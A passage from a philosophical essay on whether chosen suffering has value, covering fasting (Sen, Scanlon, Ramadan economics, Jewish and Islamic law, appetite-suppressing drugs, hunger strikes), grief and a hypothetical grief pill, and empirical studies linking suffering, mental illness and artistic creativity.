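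Sen's distinction conflicts with a common rule of rational choice, which says that someone who picks an option from a large set should pick it again from any smaller set that includes it. A woman might fast when she could have had a normal dinner, but eat if the only food were scraps, because refusing scraps hardly seems like a fast. In Sen's own example, a man who prefers *The Times* might stop reading newspapers if the government banned all the others.

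A rule that removed the option to eat or the option to go without would therefore change the act that remained. If guards take away a prisoner's food, he goes hungry but can't fast. If a law forbids anyone to go hungry, no one can fast, and meals change too, since a host can no longer show kindness to a guest by breaking a fast to eat with him. This is one reason to think a ban would take something away from people even if they never used the option it removed.

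But Sen's notation treats every lost option alike. A rule against 40-day fasts would remove an option from someone who fasts for one day, though she would hardly notice, so we still have to decide which lost options matter. His distinction also doesn't depend on hunger, because a woman who could eat and chooses not to is fasting in his sense even if she feels comfortable.

### What other people owe to someone who makes a sacrifice

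In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) imagined a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. If only the strength of people's preferences counted, his neighbours would have at least as much reason to help him build it as to help a hungry man get food. Scanlon thinks the hungry man has the stronger claim, and that we judge such claims by an objective standard of urgency, which doesn't depend only on what each person wants.

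Scanlon admitted that the reasons for using such a standard seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. In a later lecture, *The Status of Well-Being* (1996), he argued that ideas about what people owe one another shape the measures of well-being we use in moral argument, so these measures can differ from the one a man uses for his own life. This explains why the monument can matter much more to him than to his neighbours, but it doesn't fully remove the circularity, because if the standard already contains a view about what we owe people, it can't independently justify that view.

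The example shows that a man's willingness to go hungry for a project doesn't oblige anyone else to pay for it. But many people who fast want only to be left alone, and an example about requests for help doesn't show that their neighbours may make them eat. If the man later grows weak and asks for food, his claim should be as urgent as any other hungry man's, even though he chose to go hungry.

Scanlon also separates how good a life is for the person living it from how admirable it is. A life of sacrifice may be especially admirable, but only if the person really gives something up, which doesn't have to feel bad. Scanlon describes a man who abandons an ambition to help his family. His new life may contain more joy and less stress than the old one would have, but he has still lost what he would have accomplished. By the same reasoning, someone who misses a feast could be making a sacrifice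 even if they don't suffer from hunger.

### Longer and shorter Ramadans

During Ramadan, Muslims abstain from food, drink, smoking and sex between dawn and sunset. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2015), in *Does Religion Affect Economic Growth and Happiness?*, used changes in day length to study the effects of a longer fast.

The Islamic year is 10 or 11 days shorter than the solar year, so Ramadan moves through all the seasons in about 33 years. The daily fast is longer in Turkey than in Bangladesh, which is nearer the equator, when Ramadan falls in the northern summer, and shorter when it falls in winter. At the extremes, the difference is about 1.4 hours. Nobody chooses these changes, and they have nothing to do with how rich or devout either country is.

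The two economists estimated an equation of this form:

growth = β × log(daily fasting hours) + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as Turkey's institutions, and the year effect accounts for anything that affects every country at once, such as a global recession. The coefficient β measures whether a country does better or worse than usual, relative to the others, when its fast is relatively long.

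In 29 countries where at least three-quarters of the population was Muslim, a fast that was 10% longer went with growth in output per worker about 1.2 percentage points lower that year, based on data from 1950 to 2011 (β = −0.127; 0.127 × log 1.1 ≈ 0.012). The effect was close to zero in countries where less than a quarter of the population was Muslim, which makes a coincidence less likely.

Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott used answers from about 70,000 Muslims to the World Values Survey, conducted between 1981 and 2014. After longer fasts, Muslims were happier and more satisfied with their lives, even though their countries' economies had grown more slowly. A fast 10% longer made them about 5 percentage points more likely to call themselves happy, and 12 to 14 points more likely to rate their satisfaction with life above 5 out of 10. The direction of the effect is more believable than its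 size, which is surprisingly large for an extra hour or so a day during one month of the year. Everyone in a country also has the same prescribed hours in a given year, so the survey offers far fewer than 70,000 independent comparisons.

The study can't show that hunger made anyone happier. In the one survey wave with recorded interview dates, fewer than 1% of Muslims answered during Ramadan, so the results mostly describe how people felt when they were eating normally. The researchers also knew how long people were supposed to fast, but not whether they did. They compared longer fasts only with shorter ones, not with a year without Ramadan, and they call it "patently absurd" to extend their results down to zero hours.

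Ramadan also changes more than when people eat. Families and friends share a meal after sunset, mosques hold extra prayers, and people may work less. Some Muslims say they spend more time with their families, at worship or reading the Qur'an during long summer fasts. Any of these could improve a person's life for months. In a 2013 version of the paper, the researchers concluded that a direct fall in productivity could not mainly explain the slower growth, and that Ramadan changed how much people cared about work compared with religion.

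Their preferred explanation treats a congregation as a club whose members benefit from one another's commitment. A stricter fast discourages half-hearted members and leaves the others with more committed company, much as a hard-to-fake signal does. The survey gives this some support. After longer fasts, fewer Muslims were active members of religious organisations. People whose age, education and other characteristics suggested weaker commitment went to the mosque less, while the more committed went more. If this explanation is right, the hunger is useful mainly because it puts people off, and another burden could replace it, just as one could replace the pain of the kavadi.

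### What hunger is for, and who may eat

According to Religion News Service's *Is taking Ozempic during Ramadan cheating?* (2025), Muslims fast to become more pious, to seek forgiveness and to understand other people's hunger. A day's fast can teach a well-fed person something about poverty, but she knows she will eat at sunset. A poor person may not know when he will next eat, and the fear of not knowing may be worse than the hunger.

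On Yom Kippur, the Jewish Day of Atonement, the fast is part of how God purifies people of their sins. Peninei Halakha's *The Laws of the Fast*, an Orthodox guide, explains that the Torah commands *inui*, deprivation or affliction. Any food or drink breaks the rule, but the gravest penalty applies only to someone who knowingly takes enough to put the mind at ease. For food, that is the volume of a large date, about 30 millilitres. The law is therefore partly about how the person feels, but the affliction it requires is mild enough that eating a large date would end it.

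The tradition also doesn't tell people to look for pain. In the Talmudic passage reproduced in Sefaria's *Yoma No.7*, the rabbis explain that people afflict themselves by refraining from things such as food and drink, and have no duty to actively make themselves suffer. A Jew who sat in the hot sun to make the day worse would be doing something the commandment doesn't require.

Both religions limit who must fast:

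| | Muslims in Ramadan | Orthodox Jews on Yom Kippur |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Exempt | Exempt, but practise with partial fasts shortly before coming of age |
| People who are ill | Exempt if fasting could endanger their health | Must fast unless their life may be at risk |
| Other exemptions | Typically elderly people, travellers and breastfeeding women | None for pregnancy or breastfeeding alone |
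| If a person doesn't fast | Feeds a poor person instead | Eats small amounts at intervals, where that is safe |

Reform Jews are more lenient. The introduction to Weintraub's *Meditation Before Yom Kippur for One Who Cannot Fast* says that anyone who is pregnant or ill need not fast. Pregnant women especially should be protected, because a fast can also affect a child who did not choose it. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott cite research that links fasting in early pregnancy to lower birth weight and long-term disabilities.

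Orthodox tradition values affliction, but its law requires anyone who might die from fasting to eat, even if they want to fast. Peninei Halakha calls it a sin to fast anyway out of piety. If a patient believes he needs food to survive, he should generally eat even if his doctors disagree. But if the doctors think fasting could kill him, his wish to fast doesn't override their judgment.

This gives abolitionists a useful but partial precedent, because the rule protects life and doesn't limit suffering. A man with flu has to fast even if he feels dreadful, and may have to spend the day in bed. But if fasting gives him terrible pain, he may swallow a painkiller, and someone with a caffeine headache may take a caffeine pill. The rabbis evidently don't regard every pain that comes with the fast as part of its purpose.

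### Fasting on appetite-suppressing drugs

Drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces hunger and slows digestion. Many people can now fast without wanting food. Hadassah Magazine's *What Happens to Jewish Food Culture in the Age of Ozempic?* cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans using these drugs rose from 3% in 2024 to over 11% in 2026. The magazine interviewed a woman called Beth, who had started injections six months before Yom Kippur. For the first time in decades, she got through the services without thinking about food. She admitted, a little guiltily, that hunger used to make her feel solidarity with the others there.

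Muslim scholars mostly say that such a fast still counts. Qufi, in an answer based on the Hanafi school of Islamic law, *Do Weight-Loss Injections Outside the Fasting Hours Break the Fast?*, writes that the loss of appetite has no legal consequence. Islam Q&A (2024) reasons that the injections don't affect the fast because they provide no nourishment. Scholars disagree more about timing. Qufi says taking medication during fasting hours breaks the fast, while Hassan Aly, an imam interviewed by Religion News Service, thinks a daytime injection does not.

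A fast can be legally valid and still have less spiritual value. Aly says that taking a drug to treat obesity doesn't reduce that value, but that it would if a healthy person took the drug only to avoid feeling hungry. The physician and theologian Zohair Abdul-Rahman thinks it simplistic to assume that less hungry people get less from fasting. He points out that the Qur'an gives God-consciousness as the purpose of fasting and says that God wants ease for people, not hardship. If he is right, hunger is at most one way to become more aware of God. Aly's view allows hunger to matter more, though he may object mainly to the healthy person's motive of avoiding part of what she has undertaken.

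Jewish law raises the question more sharply because of *inui*, or affliction. Rabbis have argued about pills that make the fast easier. A minority forbade them because they remove the affliction. Most allowed them because their effect is mild and people also eat a good meal beforehand for the same purpose. *Peninei Halakha* sides with the majority but would forbid strong painkillers, such as opioids, taken to escape the affliction. It allows them for a patient who needs them for severe pain, because he isn't taking them to ease the fast.

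The guide also notes that some rabbis allow a patient with a damaged oesophagus to continue tube feeding on Yom Kippur, because he gets no pleasure from taste or fullness. Peninei Halakha objects that he isn't afflicted either, and concludes that he breaks a rabbinic rule. By that reasoning, a healthy person who took a powerful appetite suppressant just for Yom Kippur would have missed the point of the day, even if she ate nothing. Someone like Beth, who takes it all year for her weight, is closer to the patient with severe pain.

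Weight-loss drugs can make a fast harder. A Wegovy user with terrible thirst asked a rabbi what to do on Yom Kippur. In *Wegovy injections and the Yom Kippur fast*, Cohen (2025) told the user to begin the fast and to drink up to 40 millilitres every nine minutes if signs of dehydration appeared. Some Muslim patients told Religion News Service that they felt too sick to eat even after sunset. A doctor quoted in The National's *Doctors call for caution with weight loss drugs over Ramadan* (2026) says that vomiting and diarrhoea affect 10 to 20% of patients and are dangerous during a fast.

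Whether a comfortable fast is worth as much as a hungry one depends on its purpose. Discipline requires a temptation to resist, and Beth no longer had one. Solidarity with the poor may require some experience of hunger, but she could remember decades of it, and she could also give money to a food bank. A substitute will do for atonement, or for a vow to Murugan, only if God accepts it.

But Beth's experience isn't a good test of abolitionism, because the drug took away her desire for food as well as the discomfort. Pearce would keep the desire. Maya, who never feels bad, would still be happier with lunch than without it, so to fast she would have to turn it down. She could practise discipline and give up something she valued, but she couldn't learn what it is like to feel wretched from hunger. Her fast would lack *inui* only if affliction has to feel bad, not just worse than eating.

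### Eating disorders and hunger strikes

Fasting is a choice only while the person is able to stop. Someone with anorexia may have a full fridge and still find it almost impossible to eat. Sen measures freedom by what a person can actually do, so by his standard she may be closer to starving than to fasting. A religious fast can hide such an illness or make it worse, because other people admire the behaviour that is harming her.

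Motives for fasting can also change without anyone noticing. Hashmi reports in *Can you take Ozempic while fasting during Ramadan?* that people are combining Ozempic with Ramadan in the hope of losing weight faster. Wanting to lose weight isn't wrong, but a person who fasts mainly for that reason may keep restricting her food after the month ends, or ignore the exemptions that would protect her. A believer who accepts those exemptions has a reason to stop when fasting becomes dangerous.

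A hunger striker may intend to go on until she dies. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in a dispute over their status in prison. Sen observes in *The Standard of Living* that someone who gives her life for a cause may achieve a great deal as an agent without gaining any well-being. That could be true of a successful hunger strike, so it would be a mistake to judge the strike only by what it does for the striker.

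A hunger striker puts pressure on a government partly because other people regard starvation as urgent, whatever they think of her demands. Scanlon's example suggests that they should judge her need for food separately from her demands. She has a strong claim to food if she asks for it, but her willingness to die doesn't make her demands any more just. Most of the pressure probably comes from the danger of death rather than the hunger, so a striker who secretly took an appetite suppressant might win the same concessions.

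## Grief that people would not give up

Unlike a climber, a kavadi bearer or a person who fasts, a widow does not choose to begin suffering. She can choose only whether to accept relief. Pride and status explain less of her refusal than of a climb, since few people mourn to test themselves. But even if a drug took away her grief, she could not have what she really wants, which is her husband back. A climber who took a drug for her pain could still reach the summit.

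### A pill for the day after a death

In The New Yorker (2010), Louis Menand imagines a pill that relieves the sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite that follow a death, without weakening the mourner's love or memories. He assumes that these symptoms would go away in six months anyway, so the pill only lets her feel today as she would feel then. He guesses that most people would refuse it. But he notes that people who write about their own depression overwhelmingly recommend medication, so a general dislike of drugs can't be the whole reason.

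Menand considers three explanations for why people would not give up their grief. They may believe that they have to earn their happiness, though he points out that we admire people who are born fearless and did nothing to earn it. They may suspect that grief is useful in some way. Or they may not want to be the kind of person who feels no deep sorrow when someone they love dies.

The philosopher Sean Greenberg (2010) would take the pill without hesitation, although most of the friends and relatives he asked would not. He compares it to taking aspirin for a headache. In his view, we value emotions for the thoughts they involve. When we tell a friend about an injustice, we want her to think that it was unjust, and merely feeling angry would not be enough. That is true, but we would also be disappointed if she calmly agreed and went back to her phone. The philosopher Jennifer Church replied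 that painful feelings may make a mourner spend more time on thoughts that matter, and that grief keeps her longing alive as well as her fond memories.

Few people would blame a widow for taking a sleeping tablet before her husband's funeral, so people don't object to all relief. A pill that took her from the fifth month of grief to the sixth would probably trouble fewer people than one she took the day after he died. Many would still be uneasy if she felt fine that day without any pill, so they seem to mind that she is over his death so soon, whatever the cause.

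### Whether quick recovery shows that we matter little

Dan Moller thinks this unease is reasonable. In *Love and Death* (2007), he starts from research suggesting that most bereaved spouses recover faster than people expect. This is good news if the best reaction to a loss is the one that most benefits the person who suffers it. Moller doesn't deny that quick recovery may be best overall, but argues that it still gives us something to regret.

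He rejects the idea that people who recover quickly never cared. People also adapt surprisingly well to spinal injuries, and nobody concludes that they didn't care about walking. But he thinks being important to someone is different from being cared about, because importance depends partly on what happens when the person is gone. If a baseball team wins just as often without a certain player, the player was less important to it than he thought. If a widower is content again after a few months and soon remarries, his wife seems to have filled a role that someone else could fill.

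Moller also regrets that recovery partly blinds us to what we have lost. He suggests that we perceive value through our emotions, so a widower who no longer feels his loss no longer fully takes it in. Moller imagines the Super-resilient, who would walk through fire for their spouses but shrug and check what is on television when a spouse dies, and the Sub-resilient, who grieve as deeply after half a century as after half an hour. He thinks the Sub-resilient understand something about loss that the rest of us forget, though nobody would want to be like them.

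A weakness of the argument about importance is that it measures how much people matter by the damage their absence does. A mother who raises a son secure enough to cope with her death matters no less to him, since his security is part of the difference she made. A widower may be happy again among children, friends and habits that he owes to his first wife. To judge how much she mattered, we should compare his life with the one he would have had if they had never met.

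In another essay, *Love and Death*, Aaron Smuts disputes the argument about blindness. He accepts that losing sight of a dead person's importance is a real concern, but thinks we are mainly dismayed that we will stop caring about them. This is closer to what a woman might fear when she imagines her husband watching television the evening after her death. But this worry applies only if caring ends when the pain does, and many people say they still love someone whose death no longer hurts.

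### Grief as a source of self-knowledge

In *Finding the Good in Grief* (2017), Michael Cholbi asks what grief does for the mourner. He begins with Meursault, the narrator of Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, who doesn't grieve for his mother and so escapes one of the most painful experiences in life. Cholbi thinks we should pity Meursault rather than envy him.

According to Cholbi, we grieve for people on whom our sense of identity depends. They are usually family and friends, but a musician might also grieve for David Bowie if she had modelled her work on his. When such a person dies, our habits and plans stop making sense, and we have to ask what we care about. Grief also gives us evidence about the answer. A daughter who is angry that her late father missed her graduation learns how much she wanted to share it with him. The evidence needs interpreting, because anxiety after a parent's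 death could mean either that the parent had made us feel safe or that the parent never had.

Cholbi denies that the pain is merely something mourners must endure to gain this knowledge, like the pain of an injection. If it were, the best grief would be painless, and he doubts that painless grief would be grief at all. Mourners also seem drawn to the pain. After a close friend died, Augustine looked for him everywhere and took delight only in tears. Cholbi compares this with his own long-distance running, in which he came to find painless runs unsatisfying. He thinks taking the pain out of such activities would not improve them, just as *Romeo and Juliet* would not be better if Juliet lived.

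In *Grief's Badness and the Paradox of Grief*, Travis Timmerman defends the view that pain is bad for the person who feels it. One of Cholbi's own examples can be used to support this view. Two siblings with similar relationships to their father lose him, and one suffers less. Cholbi finds it far from obvious that she is better off. But if both loved him equally and learned as much about themselves, it is hard to see what the extra pain gave the other sibling. We may hesitate to say that the one who suffered less is better off only because we suspect that she also loved him less.

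A more serious problem is that self-knowledge doesn't seem to be what makes grief worth having. A man who has been married for 60 years may know exactly what his wife meant to him and learn nothing from her death, but his grief doesn't seem pointless. Cholbi says mourners can benefit from self-knowledge without consciously seeking it. That answers the complaint that self-knowledge would be a selfish reason to grieve, but it doesn't explain why grief is worthwhile for someone who has nothing left to learn. Cholbi concedes that when grief brings no self-knowledge, nothing compensates for its pain.

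### Why grief fades although its reason remains

Berislav Marušić's mother died suddenly in 2007, aged 55. He expected to feel the pain for the rest of his life, but within a few weeks he was living much as before. Marušić (2018), in *Do Reasons Expire?*, finds this puzzling because four plausible claims don't seem to fit together:

- Grief responds to reasons. A fever doesn't, because nothing a patient could learn would in itself end it, but Marušić would have stopped grieving if he had learned that his mother was alive.
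- His reason for grieving was her death.
- Her death is no less a loss now than it was then.
- He is not wrong to grieve less now.

Marušić says that having children to look after and a job to do were the wrong kind of reasons for his grief to subside. They made it good for him to stop grieving, but they had nothing to do with his mother, just as the comfort of a belief has nothing to do with whether it is true. The passage of time doesn't explain why his grief subsided either. If he had spent ten years in a coma after a car accident that killed her, he would not be relieved on waking to hear that she had died long ago.

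Marušić also considers whether grief is a kind of work that eventually gets finished, but grieving doesn't remove the death the way weeding a garden removes the weeds. And if he thinks of his grief as a healing process, he turns his attention from his mother to himself. He concludes that we have a "double vision" of grief that we can't overcome. From the outside, we can see that grief has done its job and may reasonably fade, but from the inside we can see only that the person is still dead. In a shorter essay, *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, he compares grief's job to the distortion in a subway map, which makes the map useful but doesn't appear on it.

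This helps explain why the pill seems disloyal. A widow who took it would stop grieving because grief hurt her, although nothing about her husband's death had changed. But natural recovery works much the same way, but more slowly, so if recovering naturally is acceptable, the pill can't be wrong for this reason alone. Marušić also says that we can't judge how well Moller's imaginary aliens respond to their reasons, because our standards for grief depend on human psychology. If so, we can't use how long humans usually grieve to show that a redesigned person grieves too little.

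One answer to the puzzle is that a reason can justify an emotion without requiring anyone to keep feeling it. A joke is still funny after people have stopped laughing. Marušić replies that this doesn't explain why there is more reason to grieve in the first week than in the tenth year. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom he quotes, offers part of an explanation. After her mother died, Nussbaum kept expecting to phone her or see her at Thanksgiving, and each time she had to change the expectation. Someone who loses a parent has hundreds of such expectations and changes them one by one, so over time there are fewer left to change.

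Marušić thinks this accounts only for the shock. He adds that his mother's absence when her grandchildren were born seemed a further reason to grieve. But if grief is partly the process of grasping what has been lost, we should expect a birth or a wedding to bring a fresh pang that passes. A pill taken the day after a death would then harm a widow if it stopped her from grasping her loss. If she could grasp all of it without agony, this explanation gives her no reason to refuse the pill.

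### Brady on bad feelings that fit

Michael Brady offers a reason to value the agony itself. He writes that some forms of suffering struck him as fitting responses to evil and misfortune. Stonestreet's review of Brady's 2018 book, *Suffering and Virtue*, sets out the argument. A virtuous person responds correctly to her circumstances, and when those are bad, as some inevitably are, the appropriate response is to suffer. So if virtue is part of a good life, some suffering is too.

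Brady accepts that suffering feels bad and is bad in itself, but he holds that suffering directed at something bad can be part of a relation that is good for its own sake. On his view, the pain of grief is bad, but being pained by a friend's death is good. The relation is an organic unity, a whole that can be good even though part of it is bad, as when a discord improves a song.

He also values suffering because it moves people to put things right. Hunger makes us eat, and remorse makes us apologise. This reason applies less well to grief, because nobody can repair a death, so his case for grief depends mostly on fittingness. He thinks suffering also communicates love by showing how much someone matters, which applies to mourning.

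Brady's definition of suffering excludes a widow who doesn't want her grief to stop, just as it excludes a runner who doesn't want her pain to stop, so the widow's grief could not be an example of valuable suffering. Brady could reply that she does want the pain to stop but has better reasons to keep it, as a dieter wants the cake she refuses. That probably describes many mourners, though perhaps not Augustine.

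Stonestreet finds the book largely convincing but suspects that a world that never needed compassion might be better than one that did, though its inhabitants would not be recognisably human. Her doubt is weaker in the case of grief if people still die in a painless world, since they would still have something to grieve about. She also wants a fuller account of when suffering is valuable, which a mourner deciding whether to take the pill would need.

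### Whether fitting grief has to hurt

Brady's argument depends on the premise that suffering is the appropriate response to something bad. An abolitionist can accept that a widow should respond to her husband's death but deny that she should suffer. One widow might know that her husband is dead and feel nothing about it. A second might think about him constantly, long for him, cancel her holiday and be willing to give up almost anything to have him back, but never feel worse than mildly sad. A third responds in the same ways but is in agony. The first seems to be missing something, but it is much less clear that the second is.

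Moller's Super-resilient resemble the first widow more than the second. They feel no distress, and they also turn on the television and remarry within weeks. They would disturb us less if they sat with the body, told stories about the dead and kept their letters, which suggests that indifference troubles us more than the absence of pain does.

Moller could answer with the evidence he cites that people need emotions to recognise value. Patients with certain emotional disorders do badly at games of chance because bad outcomes no longer seem bad to them, and psychopaths understand what they are doing to their victims without grasping why it matters. This is a good argument against Greenberg, who thinks thoughts are enough. But these people lack a wide range of emotional responses, so their difficulties don't show that a person who can feel longing and mild sadness also needs agony to recognise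 value.

Defenders of painful grief can reply that a loss is bad, not just less good than what came before, and that only an unpleasant feeling can represent it as bad. This is an objection to Pearce's proposal, in which a man's friends might mourn him at +70. If they feel wonderful while thinking about his death, they may seem not to have understood it. Pearce could say that they register the loss through the drop from +95, and that their remaining happiness is about other things. Even if this answer fails, the argument shows at most that grief has to hurt somewhat, since mild sadness is also unpleasant.

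An argument that grief has to hurt intensely would also need the premise that pain should be proportionate to the loss. If proportion means that each loss calls for a fixed amount of pain, only the Sub-resilient respond correctly, and everyone who recovers is at fault. If it means only that greater losses should hurt more than smaller ones, a mind whose maximum pain was lower than ours could meet the requirement by feeling its worst sorrow over a husband's death and its mildest over a lost umbrella.

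### How most mourners fare

The psychologist George Bonanno and his colleagues published some of the best-known evidence on recovery in 2002. They used interviews with older married Americans before one spouse died, and with the survivors 6 and 18 months afterwards. Most of the survivors followed one of five patterns:

| Depression before the death | Depression afterwards | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
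| Low | Stayed low | 46% |
| Low | Rose, then fell by 18 months | 11% |
| Low | Rose and stayed high | 16% |
| High | Stayed high | 8% |
| High | Fell | 10% |

The interviews before the death make it possible to distinguish people whom the death made depressed from those who were already depressed. In his survey of this research, Moller reports that neither repression nor an unhappy marriage seems to explain why so many people cope well. He adds that mourners are more likely to exaggerate their distress than to hide it, because others like them better when they show grief.

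Later researchers doubted that resilience is so common. In 2017 Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar reported on 421 people who had lost a spouse. About 66% were resilient when judged by life satisfaction, but only 19% when judged by negative emotion. Only 8% were resilient on all five measures, which also included positive emotion, general health and physical functioning. They had also argued that earlier estimates depended on questionable statistical assumptions. A widow can therefore avoid depression and still be sadder or less healthy than before.

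A minority of mourners remain in intense grief. American psychiatrists recognised prolonged grief disorder as a full diagnosis in 2022. It applies to adults who, at least a year after a death, still long for the dead person or think about them almost constantly, and whose grief disrupts their lives. Marie Lundorff and colleagues combined 14 studies in a 2017 review and estimated that about 10% of bereaved adults have the disorder. In a 2020 review, Manik Djelantik and colleagues estimated the rate at 49% after unnatural deaths, such as accidents, suicides and homicides. In both reviews, rates varied widely between studies.

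Treatment often helps. In a 2016 trial with 395 patients, Katherine Shear and colleagues compared combinations of an antidepressant, a placebo and a therapy designed for this kind of grief. About 83% of the patients who had the therapy with a placebo improved substantially, compared with 55% of those who had only the placebo. Adding the antidepressant did not clearly improve the results for grief, so it is not the pill Menand imagined. In the therapy, patients retell the story of the death and make plans for the future. Therapists don't ask them to stop loving the person who died, though the trial did not measure whether they did.

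Close to half the people in Bonanno's study did not suffer intensely for years after their spouse died. Their marriages seem to have been no worse than other people's, so it is very hard to believe that none of them loved the person they had married. This is evidence against the claim that love requires lasting agony. Love could still require some agony at the start, since the researchers first interviewed survivors six months after the death, and many resilient people feel sharp pangs of grief in the first weeks. To test that, we would need people who loved someone deeply and felt no intense pain at any point after the death. Jo Cameron may be such a person, but doctors did not record how she took her father's death.

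### What a ban would do to mourners

A rule against intense suffering might forbid a widow to feel intense grief. That would be useless and cruel, because, as Marušić points out, people can't decide whether to grieve or for how long. She would break the law because her husband had died. The rule could work only if someone else controlled what she could feel.

The designers of a digital person might limit the intensity of her pain and change nothing else. If her husband died, she would still know that he was dead, miss him, cry and find the house empty, but her worst pangs would stay below the threshold. If mild pain is enough for fitting grief, she would lose little of what Moller, Cholbi and Brady value. But she would lose the choice to feel more pain, and she might feel that the limit had cut her off from him. In some people that feeling could cause more distress than the limit prevented,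 although the limit would apply to that distress too.

Compulsory treatment would be worse in one respect, because someone would have to overrule her refusal. The case for overruling her is strongest when she has been unable to eat, work or look after her children for a year, and weakest on the day after the death. An absolute ban would cover both cases, since it would apply as soon as her grief became intense. If the ban made an exception for mourners, officials would have to find out what a person's pain was about. The New Yorker reports that a scan can't distinguish mild depression from the sadness of people whose football team has just lost the Super Bowl, so officials would probably have to ask her.

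The most drastic option is to change how attachment works, so that losing someone never causes intense pain. This would affect couples while both partners were alive, because a wife would know that her husband could not be devastated by her death, and Moller's worry about importance might trouble her long before she died. The dread of losing someone may also be part of why people drive carefully and sit up with a sick child. The Super-resilient protect their spouses without any prospect of grief, but Moller stipulated that they do, and nobody knows whether a real mind could work that way. A digital person whose designers had made this change before she existed would never have the chance to refuse it, unlike someone offered a pill.

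## Artists, suffering and creative work

Mourners sometimes turn their grief into a song or a painting, and people who love such works may think the misery behind them was worthwhile. They could mean that unhappy people make better art, that the struggle to make a work is part of its worth, or that audiences gain something from painful art. Someone can believe any of these and reject the others.

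### Composers and painters in mourning

In *How Are You, My Dearest Mozart?*, the economist Karol Borowiecki (2017) estimated how unhappy Mozart, Beethoven and Liszt were from 1,432 of their letters. He used software to measure the share of words in each letter that expressed negative emotions, such as "hurt", "grief" and "nervous". He compared these scores with the number of important works each man composed that year, using lists by two music experts.

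The composers wrote a greater number of important works in years when their letters were more negative, but the correlation disappeared when Borowiecki adjusted for illness, employment, marriage and differences between the three men. Even if the correlation had held, it would have been hard to interpret, because a badly received work can make its composer miserable. Borowiecki therefore used 12 unexpected deaths of parents, children and a brother, which would have upset the composers whatever was happening in their music.

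He first estimated that a death in the previous year raised the negative score by about 0.87 points, compared with an average score of around 1. He then estimated how output changed with the part of the unhappiness that the deaths explained. A rise of 0.1 points (about 9%) led to roughly 0.25 more important works a year (about 6%). Multiplying the two estimates gives about 2.2 extra important works in the year after a death. When he looked at anxiety, anger and sadness separately, only sadness came close to statistical significance (p = 0.052).

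This method works only if a death affects composing through the composer's unhappiness alone. Borowiecki found that the result held when he left out the deaths of fathers, which might have changed a composer's finances. But 12 deaths in three families are not much evidence, however many letters there are. Four of them were in Mozart's family between November 1786 and December 1789, when he was writing *Don Giovanni* and his last three symphonies. Borowiecki adjusted for age, but if Mozart was simply at his peak in those years, some of the works attributed to his sadness could be ones he would have written anyway.

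The economists Kathryn Graddy and Carl Lieberman found nearly the opposite for painters. In *Death, Bereavement, and Creativity*, they matched deaths among the friends and relatives of 33 French and 15 American artists with more than 12,000 prices for the artists' paintings. They found no evidence that a death made an artist more creative. Paintings from the year after a death sold for about 35% less, according to *Tortured artists torture their wallet*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Major museums were also less likely to own them. The size of the price drop is less certain than its direction, because an early version of the study put it at 52%, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Grief May Not Make Artists Better*.

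Both results could be true, because Borowiecki counted successes and Graddy and Lieberman compared averages. Suppose a painter usually makes 20 pictures a year, 8 of them good, and makes 30 in the year after her brother dies, 9 of them good. Her number of good pictures has risen, but the share that are good has fallen from 40% to 30%. Prices also depend on the tastes of later buyers, who may not want some subjects, such as a deathbed.

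Loss may also affect children differently. In Pacific Standard's *Contrary to Cliché, Misery May Inhibit Creativity*, Graddy and Lieberman accept that people regarded as geniuses were more likely to have lost a parent when young. Graddy told an interviewer that "you don't have to suffer to produce great art", but her data show only that a recent bereavement doesn't help on average. All these painters had presumably suffered at some time, so the study can't show how someone who had never suffered would paint.

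### Mental illness in creative professions

Population registers include ordinary artists as well as famous ones. *Creativity and mental disorder* (Kyaga, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 2011) compared about 300,000 Swedish psychiatric patients with people of the same age and sex who did not have their diagnosis. *Mental illness, suicide and creativity* (Kyaga, Landén and colleagues, 2012) extended the comparison to almost 1.2 million patients and looked separately at authors. In the table below, a number above 1 means that patients had higher odds of holding a creative job.

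| Who counted as creative | Bipolar disorder | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Artists and university teachers (2011) | 1.35 | 0.94 |
| Artists and university teachers (2012) | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Artists only (2012) | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| Authors only (2012) | 2.21 | 1.54 |

Whether creative people have more psychiatric diagnoses than others depends heavily on who counts as creative. University teachers had unusually few diagnoses, so including them hides a small excess among artists and a large one among authors. Authors also had about 1.5 times the odds of dying by suicide.

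In Danish registers, however, Biasi, Dahl and Moser (2024), in *The role of bipolar disorder and family wealth in choosing creative occupations*, found that people with bipolar disorder were 20% less likely than the general population to have a creative job. They were 50% more likely to be musicians but 15% less likely to be writers, which contradicts the Swedish result. This may be because the Swedish study counted anyone who had reported a creative job in at least one census, while the Danish study looked at jobs year by year. A writer who became too ill to work would still count as a writer in the Swedish study but would lower the Danish figure.

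Even the Swedish result for authors doesn't show that suffering improves writing, because the registers don't record how good anyone's books were. People too ill to keep an ordinary job may also turn to writing because they can do it at home. Bipolar disorder involves elevated mood as well as depression, and the review *Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder* reports that patients often credit their creativity to the high moods, when they can follow several lines of thought at once. Depression is a better test of whether misery helps, and its link with artistic work is weak except among authors.

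In both countries, the healthy siblings of people with bipolar disorder were more likely than other people to have creative jobs (11% more likely in Denmark). They may share traits that help with creative work without having the illness. This suggests that the creativity doesn't require the suffering, but also that removing every gene linked to bipolar disorder might remove useful traits. Money seems to matter far more than either, since Danes whose parents were in the richest tenth were seven times as likely to have a creative job as those whose parents were in the poorest tenth.

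### Why famous cases mislead

*New evidence on the ‘mad genius’ theory* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which the psychologist Gregory Feist and his colleagues had raters look for signs of mental disorder in biographies of 199 eminent people. They found a disorder in nearly 60% of the artists, 48% of the athletes and 35% of the scientists. The athletes were included to test whether fame alone could explain the illness. But biographers prefer dramatic lives, and they may find a breakdown more interesting in a painter than in a chemist.

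If biographers prefer to write about tormented artists, suffering can seem to improve art even when it doesn't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 equally good painters are tormented, and biographers write one book each about one in ten of the tormented painters and one in twenty of the others. They will produce 20 books about tormented painters and 40 about the rest. A third of the painters with biographies will then be tormented, compared with a fifth of all painters, although torment didn't improve anyone's work.

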